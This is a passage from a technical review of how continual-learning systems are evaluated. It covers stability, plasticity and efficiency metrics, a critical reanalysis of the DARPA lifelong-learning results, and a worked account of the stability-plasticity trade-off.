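GeppNet remembered the first task but failed to learn the second, while PathNet learned the second but forgot nearly all of the first. Judged by Ω alone, they would seem equally good.

Papers also define Omega differently, so it helps to check which version a paper uses. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* averages over all tasks at every step, including those not yet trained on. *Continual Learning for Robotics* writes the formula with only the diagonal entries of the accuracy matrix. Taken literally, that version uses only the learner's score on each task just after training on it. The forgetful learner always scored 90% at that point, so it would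 get a perfect 1 if the offline model also scored 90%.

The offline model requires a lot of training because omega and intransigence both need a new one at each stage, trained on all the data up to that point. For ten tasks, the reference models train on 55 tasks' worth of data, as much as the learner that retrained on everything, compared with 10 for a learner that trains once on each task. One set of models can serve both measures, but Hayes and colleagues recommend heavily optimised networks, and every round of tuning adds more training. Single-task experts need only 10 tasks' worth of data in total, but they can't be used to measure how well a system could do on all the tasks together.

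Kemker and colleagues needed only one reference model because they divided every score by the offline network's accuracy on the first set of data. The resulting ratio is hard to interpret if later data are easier or harder than the first set. Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximate reference where training the full one is impractical. Outside the laboratory, training a joint reference may be impossible because it requires keeping all the old data. In the setting that Hallak and Kem simulate, privacy and storage limits prevent the stations from doing so.

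### What recent papers report

Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, complained of the field's "almost exclusive focus on forgetting" and asked for measures of transfer, memory and computation as well. Three papers from 2025 are far too few to show what the field does now, but all of them go beyond forgetting:

| Paper | Overall performance | Stability | Plasticity | Cost |
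|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallak and Kem | Final average error | Average forgetting | Average error just after training | Processor time |
| Geoffroy and colleagues | Average accuracy, at each stage and over time | Forgetting measure | Intransigence | None |
| Comeau and colleagues | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting | LA | Training time |

All three measure both stability and plasticity, but with different formulas, so readers can't compare the numbers across papers. Hallak and Kem's "average plasticity" is LA expressed as an error, so lower values are better.

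*MCLC-NET* (Bhatt, Kumari and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to count leaves on a succession of crops. Its abstract ranks the network above existing methods for each of three task orders, using only one error score, AMSE. That score ranks the methods but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retaining old crops and how much from learning new ones. A farmer would need to know this to add a new crop and still get accurate counts on the old ones.

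The papers report computing time and memory use less consistently than the other measures. Geoffroy and colleagues use "Efficient" in their title and call their approach lightweight, but they report neither running time nor memory use. Hallak and Kem found that replay gave the lowest forgetting and the lowest final error on temperature, and that it used about 50% more processor time than unprotected training. They don't report how much memory the stored examples use.

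## What does measuring efficiency add?

The learner that retrained on everything was both stable and plastic, but it took too many resources to run. A learner uses three kinds of resources: data (how many examples or trials it needs), computation (how much arithmetic it performs on them) and memory (how much it needs to store).

Methods often save one resource by using more of another. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes an addition to existing methods that keeps the number of passes through the training data the same but roughly doubles the memory. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses extra computation to choose which text to train a small language model on. With 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it outperforms replay with 10 billion.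 But because the method also has to process the text it rejects, it uses 3.9 times fewer GPU-hours than replay, not 10 times fewer.

An efficient system doesn't necessarily learn well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods for large language models and finds that compressing the text a model works from makes the model more efficient but no better at learning tasks.

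### Learning speed and the single-task expert

The DARPA battery has two measures that compare a system's learning curve on each task with that of a single-task expert. Relative performance (RP) compares the areas under the two curves:

RP = sum of the system's scores during training / sum of the expert's scores over the same amount of training

Sample efficiency (SE) compares where the curves level off and how soon:

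SE = (system's plateau / expert's plateau) × (experiences the expert needed / experiences the system needed)

An experience is the smallest unit that a system can learn from, such as one simulated drive or one small batch of images. The plateau is the highest rolling average of the scores. Evaluators average both measures over all tasks, and a value above 1 means the system did better than the expert.

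Suppose a system levels off at 0.80 after 500 experiences, and the expert levels off at 0.90 after 1,500. Then

SE = (0.80 / 0.90) × (1,500 / 500) = 2.67

The system plateaus below the expert, but its score is far above the threshold of 1. Because it learns three times as fast, it would exceed that threshold with any plateau above 0.30.

RP also accounts for the time each learner spends at its plateau. If both curves rise linearly from zero and then stay flat, the system's scores over 1,500 experiences add up to about 1,000 and the expert's to 675, so RP is 1.48. Over 10,000 experiences, the totals are 7,800 and 8,325, and RP falls to 0.94. The expert's total overtakes the system's at 4,750 experiences. SE is 2.67 for both run lengths, so RP is needed to show whether the system's faster start makes up for its lower plateau. The answer applies only to a particular run length, and RP values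 from runs of different lengths aren't comparable.

RP also gives a low score to some systems that fail to learn but can score well on SE. For example, a system that never learns might stay around 0.10, with a rolling average that happens to peak after 10 experiences. Against the same expert, its SE is (0.10 / 0.90) × (1,500 / 10), or 16.7, but its RP over 1,500 experiences is only 0.22. New and colleagues restrict SE to tasks on which performance levels off. Baker and colleagues found this hard to identify in noisy learning curves, and their published results include runs in which the system may not have learned.

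New and colleagues list RP under transfer and adaptation, while Baker and colleagues list it under scalability. Both classifications are reasonable because a system can beat the expert either by benefiting from earlier tasks or by making better use of each experience.

Relative performance (RP) and sample efficiency (SE) don't measure computation or memory. A system could replay a thousand old examples after every new one, and if this improved its learning curve, its RP and SE would rise. Neither would show that the network is very large, because both compare the system with an expert that is a copy of it. The scalability condition mentions memory and time, but the battery's two measures of scalability count only experiences.

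### Measuring memory and computation

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a separate measure for each of the missing costs, and split memory into the model itself and the examples it stores. All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

Model size = average over tasks of [size after the first task / size after this task]

Stored samples = 1 − average over tasks of [memory used for stored examples / memory needed for all the training data]

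Computation = average over tasks of [operations in one training pass × ε / operations used to learn the task]

A network that adds the same number of weights for each of three tasks scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61 on model size. A learner that makes ten passes through each task's data scores 0.10 on computation when the factor ε is 1, its normal value. Evaluators can raise ε if computation scores cluster near zero.

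Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested five methods on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | Model size | Stored samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Retraining on all data so far | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.59 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
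| Learning without Forgetting | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Accuracy here is averaged over every test on tasks learned so far, not just the final tests. Retraining is the most accurate method and scores worst on two of the three efficiency measures, but its model never grows. Elastic weight consolidation uses no storage by the measure that counts stored examples, but it does store extra numbers for every weight. Its score of 0.40 is what a model would get if it tripled in size after the first task.

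The model-size and computation measures compare each method only with itself, so they don't reflect absolute model size or computation. An enormous network that never grows scores a perfect 1 on model size. The measure of stored samples is lenient because it averages storage over all tasks. The retraining learner stores no old data during the first task, 10% of the total during the second, and 90% during the tenth. The average is 45%, which gives the 0.55 in the table. With tasks of equal size, a learner that keeps everything never scores below 0.5, however many tasks it learns.

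Reporting megabytes avoids these problems. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, counts all the memory a method needs beyond the main network, whether that memory holds old examples or extra weights. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) reports that 20,000 stored images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, take up about 3,010 MB. The paper objects to comparing methods that have this store with methods that have none.

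Using more storage doesn't always bring much benefit. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals, reports 29.6 MB for Learning without Forgetting, about 35 MB for replay methods and 182.8 MB for GEM, which keeps a full set of gradients for every earlier task. In one test, a version of replay came within 2.3% of a version of GEM with a fifth of the memory.

The DARPA programme left computation out of its battery and let each team assess its own. Baker and colleagues did make a rough estimate of how much lifelong learning adds to the cost of each experience:

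overhead = time per experience over a lifetime of several tasks / time per experience for a single-task expert

For early versions of the teams' systems, this overhead ranged from 1.27 to 2.53. Baker and colleagues call the measure crude. It leaves out performance, doesn't separate learning from testing, and includes the simulator's time as well as the system's own. Including the simulator's time can hide a large increase in the system's computation. If the simulator takes 9 milliseconds per experience and the system's own computation triples from 1 millisecond to 3, the overhead is only 12/10, or 1.2.

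Overhead is still useful alongside a count of experiences, because total computing time is proportional to the product of the two. At an overhead of 2.53, the system that levelled off after 500 experiences would have used as much time as the expert does in 1,265, which is still less than the expert's 1,500. With an overhead above 3, it would reach its plateau with less data than the expert but more computing time.

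### Comparing methods on a fixed budget

Evaluators can also give every method the same budget and see which does best. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) moved towards this by plotting accuracy against the number of operations, and found that several methods "do not compete on equal footing". One of them, iCaRL, had to run all its stored examples through the network at each test.

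In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) let every method store all the data it had seen but fixed the computing budget for each of 20 training steps in advance. On 2,000 classes of ImageNet pictures, the limit was 400 iterations per step, with 1,500 pictures in each iteration. By the fifth step, that was enough to train on only about 40% of the stored pictures. Methods that did extra work in each iteration got fewer iterations. Distillation, which also trains the network to match its own earlier outputs, got 267, and the ways of choosing examples that needed more computation got 200.

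No method consistently beat a simple baseline that drew stored examples evenly from all classes. On ImageNet, the baseline beat one of the best distillation methods by only about a percentage point (55.9% against 54.9% in one test, and 64.9% against 64.0% in another). On landmark photographs, presented in the order people had uploaded them, it scored 35.7% against 26.4%.

Prabhu and colleagues had also removed the usual limit on storage, and many of the methods they tested were designed for a small store, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the computing budget. Varying that budget on the landmark photographs gives better evidence. With 40 iterations per step, the baseline finished 11.4 points ahead of distillation, and with 400 it finished 3.9 points ahead, so scarce computation evidently hurts distillation more than the baseline.

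Changing the storage budget changes how methods rank. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) compared seven existing methods on CIFAR-100. With 20 stored pictures per class, plain replay came last at 48.6%, while FOSTER came first at 66.2%. With 400 per class, replay came second at 75.7%, behind FOSTER at 77.3%. Three other methods were within a quarter of a point of replay, so its exact place means little. FOSTER took four to five times as long to train as replay. Cho and colleagues report training time but don't hold it fixed, and replay takes longer as its store grows.

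They also found that a larger store made the network worse at learning new tasks, probably because old examples came to dominate its training. Since more memory improved stability but reduced plasticity, a memory size that suits one may not suit the other.

*MIITA* (2026) finds a similar reversal with small language models. The replay method FOREVER is strongest when storage is practically unlimited, but its performance drops sharply when storage is tight. The paper's own method, which stores compact corrections instead of raw examples, does best with storage budgets of 0.1% to 2%.

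For larger language models, the most detailed comparison comes from Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*. They trained models with 3 billion weights on web pages from May 2013, then updated them month by month up to July 2024 with a fixed number of tokens. The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years, which took seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The scores below show how much worse each approach predicted text than a single model trained on all the months, so lower is better:

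| Approach | Tokens (billions) | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 220 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Half new data, half replay | 220 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| New data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new data, half replay | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The replay runs in the table also lower the learning rate over the years. With 220 billion tokens, replay is behind retraining on both older and current months. With 440 billion, it is almost level on older months and ahead on current ones, for 2.6 times less computation. Whether replay can replace retraining therefore depends on the budget. (Retraining kept its lead on some narrower tests, such as documentation for the programming library NumPy.)

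Stability and plasticity still need separate measurements when the budget is fixed. At both budgets, training only on new data gives the best score on current months and by far the worst on older ones.

A token budget also only approximates a computing budget. Li and colleagues acknowledge that elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting take more time and memory per token, but they didn't give those methods fewer tokens to compensate. They also didn't count the storage replay needs for old data. The uneven computation barely weakens their conclusion about forgetting, because both methods forgot far more than replay despite using more computation per token.

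Designers also have to decide how to use limited computation. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that using more computation for replay makes learning more stable, and that this is sometimes a better use of computation than training a larger model. A larger model also needs more computation every time someone uses it, which a computation budget for training doesn't include.

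### If hardware keeps getting cheaper

One objection to measuring computation is that the results depend on hardware and will soon be out of date. Baker and colleagues left it out partly for a similar reason: a system that needs a lot of computation at first may need less later, for instance if developers train a smaller network to imitate it. They also found computation hard to compare between teams that used different software and simulators.

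Counting work instead of time makes efficiency measurements much less dependent on hardware. Prabhu and colleagues set their budget in training iterations for this reason, and so that a badly written program wouldn't count against a good method. Researchers still have to decide how to weight each kind of work. In setting the budget for distillation, Prabhu and colleagues assume that a forward pass and a backward pass take equal computation. A common rule of thumb is that the backward pass takes twice as much, which would have given distillation 300 iterations instead of 267. That probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since distillation still trailed on the landmark photographs when the budget was four times as large.

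Cheaper computation helps every method, but it helps less when a method's workload grows faster with the number of tasks. Suppose the price of computation falls a hundredfold. With a budget that used to cover 100 tasks, a learner that trains once on each task could now learn 10,000. A learner that retrains on everything could learn only about 1,000, because its total work grows with the square of the number of tasks. Some systems may also become more efficient later, but nobody can tell by how much without measuring the early versions. Baker and colleagues say that a standard measure of resource use would be an excellent addition to their battery.

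The objection is stronger against rankings that assume particular prices. Prabhu and colleagues allow unlimited storage because keeping one benchmark dataset online cost about 6 cents a month, while one training run on it cost about $100. Cho and colleagues argue similarly. Their results are a good guide for a company with a data centre, but not for a small device with little memory or a hospital that has to delete patients' records. In those cases, the ranking with 20 pictures per class, or with none, is more relevant than the ranking with 400.

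## What happened when five systems were scored on five measures?

Evaluators in the DARPA programme scored five lifelong learning systems on all five measures in the battery: performance maintenance (PM), forward transfer (FT), backward transfer (BT), relative performance (RP) and sample efficiency (SE). Baker and colleagues report the results for 18 configurations, each of which is one version of a system in one kind of test.

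| Lead organisation | Simulated domain | Tasks | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Household robot | Recognise or find furniture and plumbing fixtures | 5 |
| Teledyne | Drone flight | Recognise emergency vehicles and traffic equipment | 2 |
| HRL Laboratories | Driving | Steer a car or a motorcycle through traffic | 3 |
| Argonne National Laboratory | Open-world exploration | Identify targets, navigate and forage | 2 |
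| SRI International | StarCraft II | Collect minerals and fight two kinds of enemy | 6 |

To pass, a system had to score above 0 on PM and above 1 on each of the other measures. Baker and colleagues call this standard perfection and accept that it can be too harsh. A PM of 0 means no net forgetting over a lifetime, and an RP of 1 means keeping up with an expert that learns only one task.

The evaluation wasn't meant to find the best system, since each domain called for a different kind of learning. It also wasn't fully independent. New and colleagues report that the teams whose systems were scored helped develop the measures and gave feedback on them during and after the evaluations. Several of the published tables also include only selected experiments, so the share of thresholds the systems met is weak evidence about lifelong learners in general.

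Comparing versions of the same system is more informative because the tasks and scoring stay the same. Each entry in the four comparisons below is the average across lifetimes, followed by the standard deviation.

| System and version | PM | BT | FT | SE | RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, DF-CNN | −0.44 ± 1.12 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.01 ± 0.09 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.94 ± 0.26 |
| Object recognition, META-KFO | −20.81 ± 15.22 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 3.40 ± 0.46 | 2.38 ± 0.40 |
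| Robot search, month 15 | −14.0 ± 20.5 | 1.19 ± 0.16 | 1.95 ± 0.97 | 1.88 ± 1.96 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| Robot search, month 18 | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 3.11 ± 2.36 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Drone, without component C5 | 1.68 ± 0.36 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 10.47 ± 0.23 | 2.33 ± 0.74 | 1.01 ± 0.03 |
| Drone, with component C5 | 0.56 ± 0.98 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 11.69 ± 0.47 | 2.74 ± 1.70 | 1.03 ± 0.04 |
| Driving, full memory protection | −2.73 ± 2.71 | 1.15 ± 0.18 | 9.96 ± 2.16 | 7.07 ± 3.44 | 1.57 ± 0.49 |
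| Driving, one-tenth protection | 0.26 ± 3.84 | 1.27 ± 0.29 | 9.52 ± 2.97 | 3.23 ± 1.42 | 2.07 ± 0.44 |

### Fast learning and lasting learning

The Pennsylvania team compared two networks for recognising household objects. A simulated robot collected pictures as it moved through 3D scans of real homes, and each task was to tell apart the objects in one category, such as chairs, sofas and cushions. DF-CNN, a factorised network, builds its model for each task partly from shared components, which is meant to limit forgetting. META-KFO uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks.

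META-KFO learned much faster than DF-CNN, with about twice the sample efficiency, and its relative performance was also higher. But it forgot far more. Its performance maintenance was −20.81, compared with −0.44 for DF-CNN, and its backward transfer of 0.91 means that learning a new task lowered the score on an old one by about 9% on average. A team that measured only learning would have chosen META-KFO, but the Pennsylvania team considered all five scores and kept developing DF-CNN because it was more stable.

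These differences are too large to be explained by chance. Baker and colleagues' published test statistics imply 36 lifetimes for each network, so the uncertainty is about 2.5 points in META-KFO's average PM and less than 0.1 in its average SE.

FT did not show the contrast at all. META-KFO's answers on a task don't change until it trains on that task, so its FT was exactly 1.00 in every lifetime, almost the same as DF-CNN's.

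### Tuning a robot to forget less

The same team built a system that searched simulated homes for a given object, such as a sink or a plant. They revised it between evaluations, which took place at months 9, 12, 15 and 18 of the programme's second phase, according to Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues (2022) in *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)*.

In the month-12 version, the robot also earned an internal reward that the system had learned to give itself. The team expected this to raise FT, RP and SE, but all three averages were below 1. PM was −60.1, which indicated that the main problem was near-total forgetting. Judging by the test statistics, the team ran only four lifetimes, far below the recommended minimum of 11, but PM was still clearly below zero. The team switched to a factorised learning algorithm, and by month 15 PM had risen to −14.0.

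For month 18 they tuned the new algorithm to raise PM, which reached 4.4, but SE fell from 1.88 to 0.83. Baker and colleagues present this as evidence of a new trade-off between robust learning, which they measure by PM, and sample-efficient learning.

The evidence for a loss of efficiency is weak. At month 15, the standard deviation of SE was larger than its average. Since SE can't go below zero when scores are positive, a few lifetimes with very high values probably pulled the average up. With about a dozen lifetimes per version, the fall of 1.05 is less than twice its uncertainty. The rise in RP from 0.75 to 0.88 is much clearer. It means that over all of training, the later version did better relative to the single-task expert.

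The comparison between DF-CNN and META-KFO is better evidence that a system can be good at either fast learning or retention without being good at both. But the two systems have different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that making one network learn faster would make it forget more.

### One component added, another weakened

Teledyne's drone learned to recognise objects from the air. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues wanted it to track its own uncertainty so that it would adapt only when conditions justified it. They ran the system with and without C5, a component that consolidates its memory, to find out what C5 contributed.

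Adding C5 raised FT from 10.47 to 11.69 and lowered PM from 1.68 to 0.56. Both PM values are above zero, so a pass/fail report would not have shown the drop. Baker and colleagues describe the result as trading stability for plasticity.

The gain in FT is solid, but the loss of PM is less certain. The test statistics for PM imply that its standard deviation without C5 was at least 2 points, not the 0.36 in the table, so the drop of 1.12 could be chance. The test statistics listed for the version without C5 also match the averages and spreads of the version with it, so Baker and colleagues seem to have swapped the two versions' labels.

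HRL's driving system, STELLAR, combined 11 components. It earned rewards for progressing towards a destination within a designated lane and lost them for collisions. One component, SCP++, protects old skills by making it harder for training to change the weights they depend on. The team cut this protection to a tenth of its usual strength and compared 15 lifetimes with 15 matched ones.

Weakening memory protection raised PM from −2.73 to 0.26 and BT by about 10%, while FT fell slightly. A simple trade-off between stability and plasticity would instead have increased forgetting and made new learning easier. The team had predicted that weaker protection would help. Each task came back several times in short blocks, so the system had only partly learned a task when its first block ended. Strong protection then preserved a poor version of the skill and interfered with learning when the task returned.

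RP rose by about 30%, while SE fell by more than half. It is odd that they moved in opposite directions, since both compare the system with a single-task expert. The less protected system may have kept improving for longer. It would then have reached its best performance later, which lowers SE, but scored higher over the whole of training, which raises RP.

These changes are not equally certain. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no real effect, was 0.0026 for SE, 0.022 for RP and 0.055 for PM. Baker and colleagues count the first two as significant. With five measures, a cautious reader would require a p-value below 0.01, and only the loss of SE meets that standard. The improvement in PM therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but the results do not support the idea that weaker protection must mean more forgetting.

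### When less forgetting means less learning

The StarCraft system alternated between a "wake" phase, in which it practised the current task, and a "sleep" phase, in which it trained on replayed experience to combine the new skill with old ones. SRI's versions for months 12, 15 and 18 differed mainly in how they generated this replay. Between months 12 and 15, with six tasks in long blocks, average FT, BT, RP and SE all rose, but PM fell from −3.70 to −5.68, so anyone following only PM would have thought the system was getting worse.

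Baker and colleagues also tested the month-15 system with its stored experiences compressed. PM rose from −5.68 to −3.67, and BT hardly changed. They call the gain in PM significant, although it is smaller than the standard error they give for either value. They leave out the other three measures "for brevity".

Sur, Faber and colleagues (2022), in *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent*, report more measures for the same kind of compression in the month-18 system:

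| Agent | PM | FT | BT | RP | Final reward, relative to experts | Seconds per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no sleep phase | −3.41 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 12,491 |
| Replay | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 32,284 |
| Replay with compression | −0.15 | 1.17 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 41,688 |

Compression almost eliminated forgetting, but it lowered the system's reward in the final test from 80% to 56% of the single-task experts' reward. RP fell from 1.17 to 0.77, so PM probably improved because the system had learned less and had less to lose. When two tasks alternated, PM also improved, from −6.13 to −0.56, while the final reward dropped from 82% to 53% of the experts'. The month-15 system may have reacted differently, but PM and BT alone can't rule out a similar loss.

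The first row of the table is awkward for the battery. An ordinary learner with no mechanism against forgetting averaged above 1 on FT, BT and RP, and its PM was close to that of the replay system. Four of the six tasks were battles with similar rewards, so practice on one probably helped with the others. Passing a threshold in this domain is therefore weak evidence that a system's lifelong learning components work. The final reward separates the two agents more clearly, but it isn't one of the five measures. (When two tasks alternated, the ordinary learner finished ahead, with 90% of the experts' reward against 82%.)

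The five measures also leave out running time, shown in the last column. Replay made each phase take about 2.6 times as long as it did for the ordinary learner, and compression added almost 30% to that. Sur and colleagues say they weren't trying to build the most efficient system, and they publish the running times so that readers can weigh them against the gains.

### How many thresholds did the systems meet?

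Baker and colleagues tested whether each configuration's average on each measure exceeded the threshold by more than the variation between lifetimes would explain. With 18 configurations and five measures, this makes 90 tests.

The paper gives two totals for the thresholds that the systems met or exceeded, 52 of 90 in the text and 45 of 85 in the caption of the table of p-values. Both remain in the version that Baker and colleagues published in the journal *Neural Networks*. Counting only averages significantly above their thresholds, at the usual 5% level, gives 49 of 90. The 45 may come from a draft with 17 configurations, since leaving out any one of the five configurations that passed four tests would give 45 of 85. The origin of the 52 is unclear.

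Some of the p-values are also misleading, because a small p-value in the Pennsylvania rows can mean that a system was significantly below the threshold. For example, the month-12 robot has a p-value of 0.003 for RP, but its RP was only 0.75. A reader who counted every small p-value as a pass would get 60.

Baker and colleagues mention no correction for running so many tests. If every system had been exactly at every threshold, 90 tests at the 5% level would still have produced four or five passes by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so that a pass requires a p-value below about 0.0006. It removes a third of the passes:

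| Measure | Configurations significantly above the threshold, of 18 | After correcting for 90 tests |
|---|---|---|
| PM | 3 | 1 |
| FT | 13 | 10 |
| BT | 9 | 3 |
| RP | 10 | 7 |
| SE | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 49 | 33 |

PM is the hardest threshold to meet, with or without the correction. Baker and colleagues find the gap between PM and FT unsurprising because they regard the two as opposite sides of the trade-off between stability and plasticity. But a large gap could appear even without a trade-off, because the thresholds aren't equally demanding. A system fails PM if it shows any net forgetting, while it can pass FT with any reliable head start on tasks it hasn't trained on.

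The choice of measure strongly affects which systems look successful. Before the correction, ten of the 13 configurations that passed FT failed PM. Four of the StarCraft configurations levelled off much sooner than the expert but did no better over the whole of training, so they passed SE but not RP.

PM alone comes close to giving the same overall verdict as all five measures, but it doesn't show how much the failing configurations differ. Only two configurations, one of the Teledyne versions and Argonne's system in the simpler of its two environments, passed all five tests. Only one other configuration passed PM. Of the 15 that failed it, four passed every other measure, and the month-12 robot passed none.

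### How closely do the measures agree?

If two measures always put systems in the same order, evaluators could drop one of them. Baker and colleagues checked for this using rank correlations. A value of 1 means the two measures give the same order, −1 means they give opposite orders, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| | FT | BT | RP | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM | 0.06 | 0.33 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
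| FT | | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| BT | | | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| RP | | | | 0.36 |

The researchers had expected strong correlations between PM and BT, which both detect forgetting, and between RP and SE, which both use a single-task expert. The correlations were only 0.33 and 0.36. The strongest was 0.45, between FT and RP. They suggest this is because a system with a head start on a task needs less experience to learn it.

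Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. This is about 20% for FT and RP and about 11% for PM and BT. None of the five measures could replace another in this evaluation, which supports using several measures together.

This support is limited because noise also weakens correlations. If two measures of almost the same ability had a true correlation of 0.9, but half of the variation in each was random, their observed correlation would be about 0.45, the same as the highest value in the table. The spreads in the DARPA results are often wide, so some of these measures could be more closely related than they appear. More lifetimes per configuration would help distinguish the effect of noise from real differences between the measures.

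PM and FT had a correlation of 0.06, so they were unrelated, not opposed. If gaining plasticity usually cost a system stability, and FT measured plasticity well, the correlation should have been clearly negative. (It may say little about the dilemma itself, since FT measures a head start and not the ability to learn.)

The only negative correlation that Baker and colleagues emphasise is −0.25, between PM and SE. They take it as support for their trade-off between robust and sample-efficient learning. Its p-value is 0.03, so unlike the three positive correlations above 0.3, it wouldn't be significant after a correction for ten correlations.

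Baker and colleagues don't give a sample size, but the p-values imply about 80 data points, so they probably used individual lifetimes. Many of those lifetimes come from the same system and aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Ranking the 18 configurations by their published averages gives a different result. PM and FT have a correlation of about 0.68, so the configurations that transferred more also tended to forget less, while PM and SE are essentially uncorrelated (−0.04).

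Neither analysis can show whether a trade-off exists within one system, because both mix different designs and domains. A strong design can score well on both measures even if its developers face a trade-off whenever they adjust it. The comparisons between versions of the same system test this better, but their results are mixed. PM and FT both rose as the Pennsylvania team revised its search robot, while adding C5 to Teledyne's drone raised one and apparently lowered the other.

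Those comparisons are also stronger evidence for using several measures than the correlations are, because individual systems can depart from even the strongest correlation in the table. That correlation was between forward transfer (FT) and RP, but META-KFO had an RP of 2.38 with no forward transfer. Teledyne's full system had the highest FT of all 18 configurations, 11.69, but its RP was 1.03, barely better than a single-task expert.

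## Must a system give up plasticity to gain stability?

In the DARPA results, some changes to a system seemed to trade stability for plasticity, but weakening the memory protection in the driving system did not increase forgetting. Other researchers describe the conflict as unavoidable. *A Survey on Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), for example, states that stability and plasticity "cannot be achieved simultaneously".

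The dilemma began as a design problem rather than a claim of impossibility. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) traces it to work that Stephen Grossberg published in 1980. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (1984), Grossberg asked how a system can ignore changes in its surroundings that don't affect its success, yet adapt rapidly to changes that do. For example, adults' ability to reach for an object seems stable, yet they adapt quickly to prisms that invert what they see. Since people manage both, Grossberg treated the dilemma as a problem that brains have solved, and he offered adaptive resonance theory as an account of how. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* likewise describes it as a problem of balancing fast learning with stable memory.

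### Why protecting old tasks slows new ones

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits forgetting by penalising changes to weights that seem important for old tasks. But because tasks share many weights, the penalty also makes new tasks harder to learn.

An imaginary network with a single weight, w, makes the conflict easy to calculate. Suppose its error is w² on task A and (1 − w)² on task B, so that A needs a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. The network learns A first, which leaves w at 0. It then trains on B with a penalty of strength λ for moving the weight, which means minimising

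(1 − w)² + λw²

The minimum is at w = 1 / (1 + λ), which gives these results:

| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Error on old task A | Error on new task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Without a penalty, the network learns B perfectly and forgets A. A stronger penalty preserves more of A but leaves a larger error on B and slows learning. If each training step moves the weight by a tenth of the slope of the training error, the weight reaches 0.488 in three steps without a penalty and in eight steps with λ = 1.

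### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Plotting one error against the other for every value of λ gives a curve, and adjusting λ only moves the system along it. In this example, √(error on A) + √(error on B) always equals 1, so one error can fall only if the other rises.

Suppose the network has a second weight, v, that affects only task B. The error on B becomes (1 − w − v)². With a penalty of strength 1 on changes to both weights, training on B ends with w and v at 1/3, and both errors are 0.11. The one-weight network can't achieve this at any value of λ, so the extra weight has shifted the curve towards better results on both tasks. If the penalty applies only to w, the weight that task A depends on, training can leave w at 0 and set v to 1, which makes both errors zero.

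Measuring stability alone can't distinguish these two kinds of change. In the one-weight network with λ = 1, both errors are 0.25. Raising λ to 2 or adding the second weight would cut the error on A to 0.11. But raising λ would increase the error on B to 0.44, while adding the weight would reduce it to 0.11.

A stability score and a plasticity score for each method aren't always enough to show which method is better. If a new method forgets less than an old one but also learns less, its trade-off curve may be better, worse or the same. To find out, researchers have to run both methods at many settings and compare the best combinations of stability and plasticity that each can reach.

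### Methods that forgot little and learned little

The best-known evidence that real methods buy stability with plasticity comes from class-incremental learning, in which new classes arrive in stages and the system must choose among all the classes so far. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 500 classes of ImageNet pictures and then on five further sets of 100, with 20 stored pictures for each old class. They wanted to know whether the later stages had improved the network's features, the internal description of a picture on which its final layer bases its answer. After each stage, they froze the features, trained a new final layer on all 1,000 classes and measured its accuracy:

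| Method | Features from first stage | Features from last stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | −7.9 |
| POD | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | +0.3 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | +0.7 |
| SSIL | 62.5 | 63.5 | +1.0 |
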